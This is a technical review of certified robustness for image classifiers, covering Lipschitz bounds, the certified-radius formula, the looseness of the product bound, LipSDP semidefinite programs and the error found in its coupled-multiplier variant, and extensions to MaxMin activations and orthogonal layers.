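# Neural networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, compared with semidefinite-programming certification

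## How a Lipschitz bound certifies a prediction

A neural-network image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. For many trained networks, changes to the pixels that are too small for a person to see can give a different class the highest score. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Two research groups described the effect independently in 2013 and 2014, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds.

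Many defences against these perturbations stop known attacks but later fail against better ones. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that soon after the ICLR machine-learning conference announced its accepted papers that year, other researchers reported that many of the defences among them did not adequately protect the networks. A certified defence proves that no perturbation below a stated size can change the prediction for a particular image. The proof discussed here needs a single number about the network, a limit on how fast its scores can change as the input changes. An engineer can compute this limit for a finished network or design the network so that the limit holds from the start of training. The two methods differ in how tight the limit is, how much computing it takes and how accurate the resulting classifier can be.

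### Lipschitz bounds and the spectral norm

Write $\|v\|$ for the Euclidean length of a vector $v$. A number $\gamma$ is a Lipschitz bound for a function $f$ if

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\| \le \gamma\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

for every pair of inputs. The smallest such number is the Lipschitz constant. For $f(x)=|x|$ the constant is 1, and 2 and 50 are also valid bounds, only less useful ones. Trying many pairs of inputs and recording the largest ratio gives a number at or below the constant, so sampling cannot produce a guarantee.

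The Lipschitz constant of a linear map $x \mapsto Wx$ is the spectral norm $\|W\|$, which is the largest singular value of $W$ and the greatest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. Adding a bias vector shifts all outputs equally, so it does not change the Lipschitz constant.

### The certified radius

Let $F$ be the vector of class scores, with Lipschitz bound $L$, and suppose that the network classifies the image $x$ correctly as class $t$. The margin $m$ is the score of class $t$ minus the highest score of any other class. Take any rival class $j$ and let $e_t$ and $e_j$ be the vectors with a single 1 in position $t$ or $j$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap between the two scores by

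$$\left|(e_t-e_j)^\top\big(F(x+\delta)-F(x)\big)\right| \;\le\; \|e_t-e_j\|\,\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\| \;\le\; \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the second is the definition of $L$. The gap starts at $m$ or more, so it stays positive as long as $\|\delta\| < m/(\sqrt2 L)$. Nothing in the argument depends on which rival $j$ is, and so the prediction cannot change within the radius

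$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ covers the worst case, in which the top score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form. They also proved a refinement that replaces $\sqrt2 L$ with the Lipschitz bound of the network below its last layer, multiplied by the distance between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show that the factor for the $\ell_p$ norm is $2^{1-1/p}$, which equals $\sqrt2$ at $p=2$.

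For a network with $L=1$ and an image with margin 0.5, the certified radius is $0.5/\sqrt2 \approx 0.354$. Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report results at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The certificate therefore covers this image at the first two radii but not at the third, which would need a margin of about 0.6. If the best available bound were 2 instead of 1, the radius would halve to 0.177, and the certificate would cover the image only at 36/255. These distances are small, since a perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image changes each value by less than 1/255.

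A large margin cannot certify a prediction without a Lipschitz bound, since multiplying every score by ten multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one test image for two networks. The margin of an ordinary residual network is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero at a distance of about 0.07. For a network with Lipschitz bound 1, the certificate alone guarantees a radius of about 0.24.

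### Accuracy, with and without a guarantee

Papers in this literature often report three percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share classified correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. Empirical robust accuracy is the share classified correctly under a particular attack of size $\varepsilon$. The true robust accuracy lies between certified and empirical robust accuracy, because certification can fail for images that are safe and an attack can fail to find a perturbation that causes a misclassification.

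The certified radius can be much smaller than the perturbations a network withstands under attack. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on photographs of house numbers to enlarge its certified radii. It kept an accuracy of 86.9% under a strong attack of size 0.2, but they could certify more than half of the test images only to a radius of 0.029. The attack result does not prove that the network is safe at 0.2, and the network may still be safe at 0.03 despite the small certificate.

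A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. The proof above also works with the predicted class in place of the correct class, so when a network confidently misclassifies an image, the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood. A classifier that assigns every input to the same class has an unlimited certified radius everywhere, but only 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the network classifies correctly.

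Most results in this field come from four labelled photo datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with small images in 10 and 100 classes; Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes; and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and much larger images.

### The product bound and why it is loose

The simplest way to bound a whole network is to bound each layer and multiply the bounds. If $f$ has bound $L_f$ and $g$ has bound $L_g$, then $g(f(x))$ has bound $L_g L_f$, because $f$ multiplies distances by at most $L_f$ and $g$ multiplies the result by at most $L_g$. The activation function ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, has slope between 0 and 1, so it never increases distances. For a network of linear layers with ReLU between them, the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices is therefore a Lipschitz bound, called the product bound.

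A two-neuron network shows how the product of the layers' spectral norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a hidden layer with weights $(1,-1)^\top$ and an output layer with weights $(1,1)$ compute the absolute value, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Each weight matrix has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. At most one neuron is active for any input, but the bound allows for both contributing at once.

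The error compounds in larger networks. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) explain that the product bound is exact only if each activation layer maps the most-stretched output direction of one matrix onto the direction that the next matrix stretches most. An activation layer can only shrink each coordinate separately, so it can do little to align these directions. They calculate that each activation layer multiplies the overestimate by about $\pi$ in an idealized case with wide layers, random directions and one dominant singular value per matrix.

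They also measured the error on trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With only two inputs, a grid search over the input plane closely approximates the true Lipschitz constant.

| Linear layers | Product bound | Constant by grid search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

With ten layers, radii certified from the product bound would be more than a thousand times smaller than those the true Lipschitz constant allows. For AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, Scaman and Virmaux computed a product bound of 36 million, which is too large to certify a usable radius.

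### Why nobody computes the exact constant

A ReLU network is linear on each region of input space where the same neurons are active. For one hidden layer with weight matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$, the slope on such a region is the matrix $M_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,M_1$, where $\sigma$ holds a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this matrix over the patterns $\sigma$ that occur, and $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ patterns. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They chose weights that turn the problem into maximizing a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

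Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis showed in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) that, under a standard complexity assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant to within a nearly linear factor in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, for three-layer networks, approximating it within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, including in the Euclidean norm. Restricting networks to convex functions does not make the problem easy either, according to *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026).

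If P ≠ NP, every Lipschitz bound computable in polynomial time overestimates the true constant by an arbitrarily large factor on some networks. But this is a worst-case result about arbitrary weights, and a designer who controls the weights can choose networks whose bounds are tight.

### Three ways to control the bound

One option is to add a penalty to the training loss, such as the sum of the weight matrices' squared spectral norms or the distance of each matrix from an orthogonal one. Because training must also reduce the classification loss, the penalty lowers the bound without fixing it at a chosen value, and the bound still has to be computed after training.

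Another approach is to train the network in the ordinary way and check it afterwards, with either the product bound or a tighter one. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, say that LipSDP, a method based on semidefinite programming, gives the most accurate bounds computable in polynomial time but is practical only for relatively small fully connected networks. A tighter bound does not make the network itself less sensitive. Training also affects how loose the product bound is. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that, for a small convolutional network, their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find after ordinary training. The ratio fell to 1.4 when they trained with the bound in the loss.

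The remaining option is to construct the network so that every weight setting training can reach satisfies the bound. This is difficult because the set of weights that satisfy a given Lipschitz bound is not convex, and an ordinary gradient step can leave it. Earlier work kept the weights inside the set with projections or barrier terms, which according to Wang and Manchester became a major bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons. They instead use a direct parameterization, which is a differentiable map $\mathcal{M}$ from $\mathbb{R}^N$ to the weights such that $\mathcal{M}(\theta)$ satisfies the bound for every $\theta$. The optimizer adjusts $\theta$ without constraints, and the network uses the weights $\mathcal{M}(\theta)$.

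For a single weight $w$ that must lie in $[-1,1]$, the maps $w=\tanh\theta$ and $w=\sin\theta$ are both direct parameterizations. The sine is also complete, because it reaches every allowed value, while the hyperbolic tangent never reaches $\pm1$. This difference can matter a good deal for matrices, since a map that misses part of the allowed set may miss the most accurate networks in it. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead leaves the weights unparameterized and changes the optimizer so that each step lands on an allowed matrix.

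### Positive semidefinite matrices and the Schur complement

The tighter bounds and several of the constructions rely on positive semidefinite matrices. A symmetric matrix $A$ is positive semidefinite, written $A\succeq0$, if $v^\top A v\ge0$ for every vector $v$, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalue. It is the matrix counterpart of a nonnegative number. The Lipschitz condition $\|Wx\|^2\le\gamma^2\|x\|^2$ for all $x$ can be rewritten as $x^\top(\gamma^2 I-W^\top W)x\ge0$ for all $x$, which means that $\gamma^2I-W^\top W\succeq0$.

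That condition contains the product $W^\top W$, which is awkward when $W$ is itself unknown. The Schur complement removes the product by moving to a larger matrix. Consider

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}A & B^\top\\ B & C\end{pmatrix},$$

where $C$ has only positive eigenvalues. For a vector with parts $x$ and $y$, the quantity to keep nonnegative is $x^\top Ax+2y^\top Bx+y^\top Cy$. With $x$ fixed, the choice $y=-C^{-1}Bx$ makes it as small as possible, and what remains is $x^\top(A-B^\top C^{-1}B)x$. So $M\succeq0$ exactly when the smaller matrix $A-B^\top C^{-1}B$, the Schur complement of $C$, is positive semidefinite. Setting $A=C=\gamma I$ and $B=W$, with $\gamma>0$, gives

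$$\begin{pmatrix}\gamma I & W^\top\\ W & \gamma I\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \|W\|\le\gamma.$$

For a single number $w$, the matrix on the left has eigenvalues $\gamma+w$ and $\gamma-w$, so the condition reduces to $|w|\le\gamma$, as expected. Both $W$ and $\gamma$ now enter linearly, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality. A semidefinite program minimizes a linear quantity, such as $\gamma$, subject to linear matrix inequalities. This problem is convex, and standard solvers can handle it.

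A direct parameterization can make the large matrix positive semidefinite by construction. Any matrix of the form $PP^\top$ is positive semidefinite, because $v^\top PP^\top v=\|P^\top v\|^2$. A designer can therefore build the large matrix as $PP^\top$ from a free factor $P$ and read the weights off its blocks. These weights satisfy the inequality without the need to solve a semidefinite program, provided that $PP^\top$ has zeros and diagonal blocks where the network's structure requires them.

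## LipSDP: bounding a trained network with a semidefinite program

The product bound uses only the fact that the activation function never increases distances. With ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, raising a neuron's input also never lowers its output. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduces LipSDP, a semidefinite program that uses both facts for every neuron at once. The program treats the trained weights as fixed and returns a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

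### From the slope of one neuron to a matrix inequality

An activation function $\sigma$ is slope-restricted on $[0,1]$ if the line through any two points of its graph has a slope between 0 and 1. Compare the network at two inputs, and write $\Delta$ for the change in a quantity from one input to the other. If the value entering neuron $i$ changes by $\Delta v_i$, the neuron's output changes by $\Delta z_i=s_i\,\Delta v_i$ for some $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Therefore

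$$\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i)=s_i(1-s_i)\,\Delta v_i^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

A function that is only 1-Lipschitz can violate this inequality. For example, the absolute value has slope $-1$ for negative inputs, which makes the product negative.

Each neuron's inequality stays true after multiplication by a weight $\lambda_i\ge0$, and so does the sum over all neurons. Let the multiplier $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix that holds these weights. Then, with a factor of 2 for later convenience,

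$$2\,\Delta z^\top\Lambda(\Delta v-\Delta z)\ \ge\ 0.$$

Now take a network with one hidden layer, $z=\sigma(W_0x+b_0)$ and $y=W_1z+b_1$. The biases cancel in differences, which leaves $\Delta v=W_0\Delta x$ and $\Delta y=W_1\Delta z$. The aim is to prove $\|\Delta y\|\le\gamma\|\Delta x\|$, or equivalently $\gamma\|\Delta x\|^2-\frac1\gamma\|\Delta y\|^2\ge0$. For this it is enough to find a multiplier such that

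$$\gamma\|\Delta x\|^2-\tfrac1\gamma\|W_1\Delta z\|^2\ \ge\ 2\,\Delta z^\top\Lambda(W_0\Delta x-\Delta z)$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, because the right-hand side is nonnegative for every change that the network can produce. The activation function no longer appears. In exchange, the inequality must also hold for pairs $(\Delta x,\Delta z)$ that no two inputs produce, and so the bound can come out too large.

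Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression in $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, which is nonnegative for all vectors exactly when

$$\begin{pmatrix}\gamma I & -W_0^\top\Lambda\\ -\Lambda W_0 & 2\Lambda-\frac1\gamma W_1^\top W_1\end{pmatrix}\succeq0.$$

The term with $1/\gamma$ is not linear in $\gamma$, but it has the form of a Schur complement. Undoing the complement adds a row and a column of blocks and removes the fraction:

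$$\begin{pmatrix}\gamma I & -W_0^\top\Lambda & 0\\ -\Lambda W_0 & 2\Lambda & -W_1^\top\\ 0 & -W_1 & \gamma I\end{pmatrix}\succeq0.$$

In a deeper network every hidden layer has its own diagonal block $\Lambda_k$. A layer's inequality involves only that layer and the one before it, so nonzero blocks appear only on the diagonal and directly beside it. With weight matrices $W_0,\dots,W_L$, the condition in the form that Wang and Manchester use is

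$$\begin{pmatrix}
\gamma I & -W_0^\top\Lambda_0 & & & \\
-\Lambda_0W_0 & 2\Lambda_0 & -W_1^\top\Lambda_1 & & \\
 & -\Lambda_1W_1 & \ddots & \ddots & \\
 & & \ddots & 2\Lambda_{L-1} & -W_L^\top\\
 & & & -W_L & \gamma I
\end{pmatrix}\succeq0.$$

For fixed weights, every entry of this block-tridiagonal matrix is linear in $\gamma$ and the $\lambda_i$. Minimizing $\gamma$ is therefore a convex problem, whose unknowns are $\gamma$ and one $\lambda_i$ per hidden neuron. Training the weights under the same condition is harder, because each $\Lambda_kW_k$ is then a product of two unknowns.

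### Two networks worked by hand

Take two ReLU neurons with input weights $(1,-1)$ and no biases. With output weights $(1,1)$ they compute $|x|$, for which the product bound is 2 and the true constant is 1. Set $\Lambda=I$ and $\gamma=1$. The smaller form of the matrix inequality becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1\\-1&1&-1\\1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}=pp^\top\succeq0,\qquad p=(1,-1,1)^\top.$$

LipSDP therefore certifies a bound of 1, which is exact. The output changes by $(s_1-s_2)\,\Delta x$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are slopes. LipSDP restricts both slopes to between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. The product bound also allows slopes down to $-1$, so their difference can reach 2.

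With output weights $(1,-1)$ the same neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$. The true constant is again 1, and the output changes by $(s_1+s_2)\,\Delta x$. In this network the two slopes always add up to 1. But LipSDP has a separate inequality for each neuron and none linking them, so it allows $s_1=s_2=1$.

To see what this costs, insert $\Delta x=1$ and $\Delta z=(1,-1)^\top$ into the condition. The change $\Delta v$ is also $(1,-1)^\top$, so the term with the multiplier vanishes whatever $\Lambda$ is. What remains is $\gamma-4/\gamma\ge0$, which forces $\gamma\ge2$. The value 2 is attainable, since $\Lambda=I$ and $\gamma=2$ give

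$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&1\\-1&\frac32&\frac12\\1&\frac12&\frac32\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 0, 2 and 3. For the identity function, then, LipSDP is no better than the product bound, and both are twice the true constant.

### The multiplier error in the 2019 paper

An obvious remedy is to add inequalities that couple the neurons, and the 2019 paper included a variant that did this. It enlarged the set of multipliers from diagonal matrices to

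$$\Lambda=\sum_i\lambda_{ii}\,e_ie_i^\top+\sum_{i<j}\lambda_{ij}\,(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top,\qquad\lambda_{ij}\ge0,$$

where $e_i$ is the vector with a single 1 in position $i$. Each added term amounts to the claim that any two neurons with the same activation function satisfy

$$(\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j)\big((\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)-(\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j)\big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The claim is false for changes between two inputs. A similar statement is true at a single input, because $(v_i,z_i)$ and $(v_j,z_j)$ are then two points on one graph, and the slope restriction applies to the line through them.

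Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved it with two ReLU neurons. If the first neuron's input rises from $-1.5$ to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1, then $\Delta v=(1.5,1)$ and $\Delta z=(0,1)$, and the left-hand side is $(-1)(0.5+1)=-1.5$. The paper gives twice this quantity as $-2$ when it should be $-3$, but any negative number refutes the claim.

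They also found a complete network that receives a false certificate. It computes $\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5$, which is close to a cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ and has a steepest slope just under 1. The input weights are $(-1,-1)$ and the output weights are $(-1,1)$. Choose

$$\Lambda=\frac1\gamma\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $\Lambda W_0=0$, and the lower-right block $2\Lambda-\frac1\gamma W_1^\top W_1$ equals $\Lambda$, which is positive semidefinite. The matrix inequality holds for every positive $\gamma$, so the program would certify a bound arbitrarily close to zero for a nonconstant function.

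Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) explained the error in the proof in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*. The proof held one input fixed and treated each neuron's change in output as a function of its change in input, $\Delta v_i\mapsto\sigma(v_i+\Delta v_i)-\sigma(v_i)$. It then applied a lemma that requires all neurons to share one function, but these functions differ whenever the starting values $v_i$ differ. In the tanh network, the biases put the two neurons at different points on the curve, so equal changes in their inputs produce unequal changes in their outputs.

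Of the three variants in the 2019 paper, the error invalidates only LipSDP-Network, which used the coupled multipliers, so the values reported for it are not guaranteed bounds. LipSDP-Neuron, with one weight per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer, with one weight per layer, use diagonal multipliers and remain correct. Later papers usually mean LipSDP-Neuron when they write LipSDP. However, Luo and colleagues still state the program with the coupled multipliers in their 2026 review, so anyone who implements LipSDP from a secondary source should check that the multiplier is diagonal.

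Some inequalities that couple neurons are valid. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) characterizes every quadratic inequality that holds for changes across a layer of ReLU neurons, and on a small example it obtains a smaller Lipschitz bound than LipSDP. The complete set involves copositivity conditions, which require a quadratic expression to be nonnegative for all vectors without negative entries. Checking these conditions is computationally demanding, so a practical method has to use a subset or a relaxation.

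### How far the bound can lie from the true constant

Even the complete set could not give the identity function a bound below 2. With a bias of 1 on both neurons, the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which equals $2x$ between $-1$ and 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. Biases cancel in the derivation and do not appear in the matrix inequality. The two networks therefore receive the same bound, which must be at least 2 to be valid for both.

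*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) defines the formal Lipschitz constant as the largest slope a network would have if each neuron's slope could take any value in $[0,1]$ independently of the others. For a ReLU network, this is also the largest Lipschitz constant its weight matrices can produce over all choices of biases, because suitable biases can activate any chosen set of neurons at a given input. LipSDP's bound is never below the formal constant.

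The formal constant can exceed the true constant by any factor. Two identical neurons with output weights 1 and $-1$ compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=0$, so the true constant is 0 while the formal constant is 1. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for hidden layers of width $d$ by constructing ReLU and tanh networks whose true constant ranges from 0 to a multiple of $d$ when only the biases change. They conclude that the overestimate can grow exponentially with depth.

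LipSDP adds its own error on top of the formal constant, but this error is small for shallow networks. For networks with one hidden layer and a single output, Wang, Prakriya and Jha show that LipSDP is the dual of a semidefinite relaxation of the kind used for Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph into two parts with as many edges as possible between them. Nesterov proved in 1998 that such relaxations overestimate the optimum by a factor of at most $\pi/2$. The formal constant is the square root of the quantity that the relaxation bounds, so LipSDP is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$ times the formal constant in the Euclidean norm.

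Three neurons in the plane are enough to produce a gap of this kind. Let $f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^3\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i^\top x)$, where the $a_i$ are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The sum of any two has length 1 and the sum of all three is zero, so the formal and true constants are both 1. By symmetry, the best choice of $\Lambda$ is $\lambda I$, which reduces the matrix inequality to $2\lambda\ge3/\gamma$ and $\gamma\ge\frac34\lambda$. The smallest $\gamma$ that satisfies both is $\sqrt{9/8}\approx1.06$, which is 6% too high. The product bound for the same network is about 2.12.

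Wang, Prakriya and Jha analyse a different semidefinite program for perturbations measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. They prove that it overestimates the formal constant by a factor of at most the Grothendieck constant, which is below 1.783. On a network with 16 hidden neurons, their program gave a bound of 185.2, while the exact formal constant, which they found by trying every activation pattern, was 175.2. Converting a Euclidean bound to $\ell_\infty$ is much cruder because it multiplies the bound by the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 for a 32-by-32 colour image.

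Improving on the factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ is NP-hard for the matrix-norm problem that underlies the Euclidean case. Improving on the Grothendieck constant is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture, a standard assumption in complexity theory, is true. The two approximation guarantees cover only networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Wang, Prakriya and Jha do not prove a constant factor for deeper networks, but they conjecture that LipSDP is hard to improve there too.

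### Earlier certificates and the original experiments

LipSDP was not the first method to improve on the product bound by using the shape of the activation function. Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, started from the fact that ReLU is the average of the identity and the absolute value, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)=\frac12v+\frac12|v|$. A network with one hidden layer is then the average of a linear map $W_1W_0$ and a map with Lipschitz bound $\|W_1\|\|W_0\|$, which gives the bound

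$$\tfrac12\big(\|W_1W_0\|+\|W_1\|\,\|W_0\|\big).$$

For the two networks worked by hand, this equals $\frac12(0+2)=1$ and $\frac12(2+2)=2$, the same values as LipSDP. The bound is hard to compute for deep networks because each further layer doubles the number of terms. Combettes and Pesquet tested the version for three weight matrices on 1,000 random networks with layer widths 8, 10, 6 and 3. Their bound averaged 67% of the product bound, and the formal constant averaged 45%. Even an exact calculation that ignored the biases would therefore have reduced the product bound by only a little more than half, on average, on networks this small.

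Fazlyab and colleagues compared LipSDP with this method and with an approximation by Scaman and Virmaux, using networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST handwritten digits to a test accuracy above 97%. LipSDP-Neuron gave the lowest bounds. The paper shows the gains over the product bound only in plots. Kuang and colleagues inferred from one of these plots, for a 100-layer network with random weights, that the product bound was too large by a factor of more than $10^{20}$.

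The 2019 paper also reports that its bounds on the trained networks nearly coincide with the true constants. This conclusion relies on using the norm of the multiplied weight matrices, $\|W_L\cdots W_0\|$, as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This norm is the slope the network would have with every neuron active, and there may be no input that activates them all. For the identity network, the norm is 2, twice the true constant. The comparison therefore shows that LipSDP came close to the formal constant on these networks, but not how close either was to the true constant.

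Solving times on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory rose steeply with width. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons, 28 seconds with 1,000 and just over 12 minutes with 3,000. LipSDP-Layer took about two-thirds as long with 3,000 neurons. To handle deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues cut them into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece and multiplied the results. They bounded a network of 500 layers and 50,000 neurons this way in about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer, but multiplying the bounds introduces an overestimate wherever two pieces meet. The matrix inequality grows with depth, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes several faster methods that avoid handling it whole.

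LipSDP's advantage over the product bound comes partly from how it handles rescaled neurons. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Doing this to one neuron in the network for $|x|$ raises the product bound from 2 to 10.1. LipSDP-Neuron still gives 1, because the neuron's own weight in the multiplier compensates for the rescaling. LipSDP-Layer cannot compensate for rescaling a single neuron, because it has only one weight for the whole layer.

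Kuang and colleagues measured the effect of this rescaling on a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer. The product bound was 26.8, and ECLipsE, a faster approximation to LipSDP, lowered it to 17.9 in just under five minutes. Searching for the rescaling that minimizes the product bound gave 21.9 in 31 seconds, more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. They add that for some networks, such as those trained with an adaptive optimizer, the remaining difference almost disappears.

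### Extending LipSDP to activations that sort

LipSDP requires each neuron's output to depend only on that neuron's input. Many networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds use an activation called MaxMin, which pairs neurons and outputs the larger and smaller value of each pair. GroupSort generalizes this by sorting the values in larger groups. Sorting only rearranges values, so gradients keep their length when they pass back through the layer, whereas ReLU sets some of their components to zero. But each MaxMin output depends on two inputs, so the slope of a single neuron can't describe it.

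It is possible to write MaxMin with ReLU, as

$$\max(v_1,v_2)=v_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1-v_2),\qquad \min(v_1,v_2)=v_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(v_2-v_1).$$

Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, applied the slope inequalities to this form. The best bound they could obtain for MaxMin was $\sqrt2$, although sorting is 1-Lipschitz. As with the identity function, the bound is loose because the inequalities allow both ReLU neurons to have slope 1. The two neurons have opposite inputs, so their slopes always add up to 1.

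They therefore replaced the slope inequalities with two properties of sorting. Within each group $g$, sorting does not increase distances, so $\|\Delta z_g\|^2\le\|\Delta v_g\|^2$. It also preserves the sum of the values, so $\mathbf 1^\top\Delta z_g=\mathbf 1^\top\Delta v_g$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. The inequality needs a nonnegative weight $\lambda_g$, while the equality can take a weight $\mu_g$ of either sign. Let $T$ be the matrix with diagonal blocks $\lambda_gI+\mu_g\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$. The two properties together give $\Delta z^\top T\Delta z\le\Delta v^\top T\Delta v$. For one hidden layer, the semidefinite program then looks for the smallest $\gamma$ such that

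$$T-W_1^\top W_1\succeq0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\gamma^2I-W_0^\top TW_0\succeq0.$$

These conditions prove the bound in one line:

$$\|\Delta y\|^2\le\Delta z^\top T\Delta z\le\Delta v^\top T\Delta v\le\gamma^2\|\Delta x\|^2.$$

The choice $T=\|W_1\|^2I$ gives the product bound, so the program's bound is never larger, and it can be much smaller. For example, with input weights $(1,-1)$, output weights $(1,1)$ and MaxMin in place of ReLU, the network computes $\max(x,-x)+\min(x,-x)=0$. Setting $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=1$ makes $W_0^\top TW_0$ zero, and the program gives the exact Lipschitz constant, 0, while the product bound is 2.

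Pauli, Havens and colleagues tested the method on MaxMin networks trained on MNIST. The largest slope across 200,000 random inputs is a lower bound on a network's true Lipschitz constant.

| Layers and neurons per layer | Largest sampled slope | LipSDP with sorting properties | LipSDP with MaxMin written as ReLU | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 | 21.0 | 22.6 | 23.9 | 23.5 |
| 5 layers, 64 | 232 | 387 | 623 | 521 |
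| 8 layers, 64 | 258 | 722 | 1,684 | 1,241 |
| 18 layers, 128 | 536 | 24,271 | not computed | 74,167 |

They computed the bound with MaxMin written as ReLU for eight networks. It was worse than the product bound for five of them, including the three in the table, and the three exceptions all had two layers. Using MaxMin's sorting properties gave the lowest bound every time, and on the smallest network the result was within 3% of the formal constant. The advantage over the product bound grew with depth, but so did the gap between the certified bound and the sampled slopes. At 18 layers the certified bound was 45 times the largest sampled slope. If the true constant is close to that slope, the certified radii would be about 45 times smaller than necessary. These networks had no constraints on their weights. When the weight matrices also preserve the length of gradients, the Lipschitz constant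 is exactly 1 and the product bound is already tight, so a semidefinite program cannot improve it.

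## Orthogonal and nearly orthogonal layers

Most networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds constrain each layer separately. Every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and every activation function is 1-Lipschitz, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds is at most 1. Certifying an image then takes one forward pass.

This makes the certificate valid but not necessarily useful. If the product bound is still loose, the network is much less sensitive than the bound allows, and its margins stay small.

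### Why dividing by the spectral norm is not enough

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to replace each matrix $W$ with $W/\|W\|$, which is called spectral normalization. The largest singular value becomes 1, but the others can be far smaller. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by $W^\top$ at every layer, so if ten layers each halve its length, only about a thousandth of that length remains at the first layer. Signals shrink in the same way on the forward pass.

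An orthogonal matrix, which satisfies $Q^\top Q=QQ^\top=I$, avoids the loss because all its singular values are 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. A matrix with more rows than columns can still have orthonormal columns, which preserve the length of its inputs. A matrix with more columns than rows can have orthonormal rows, which preserve the length of gradients backpropagated through it.

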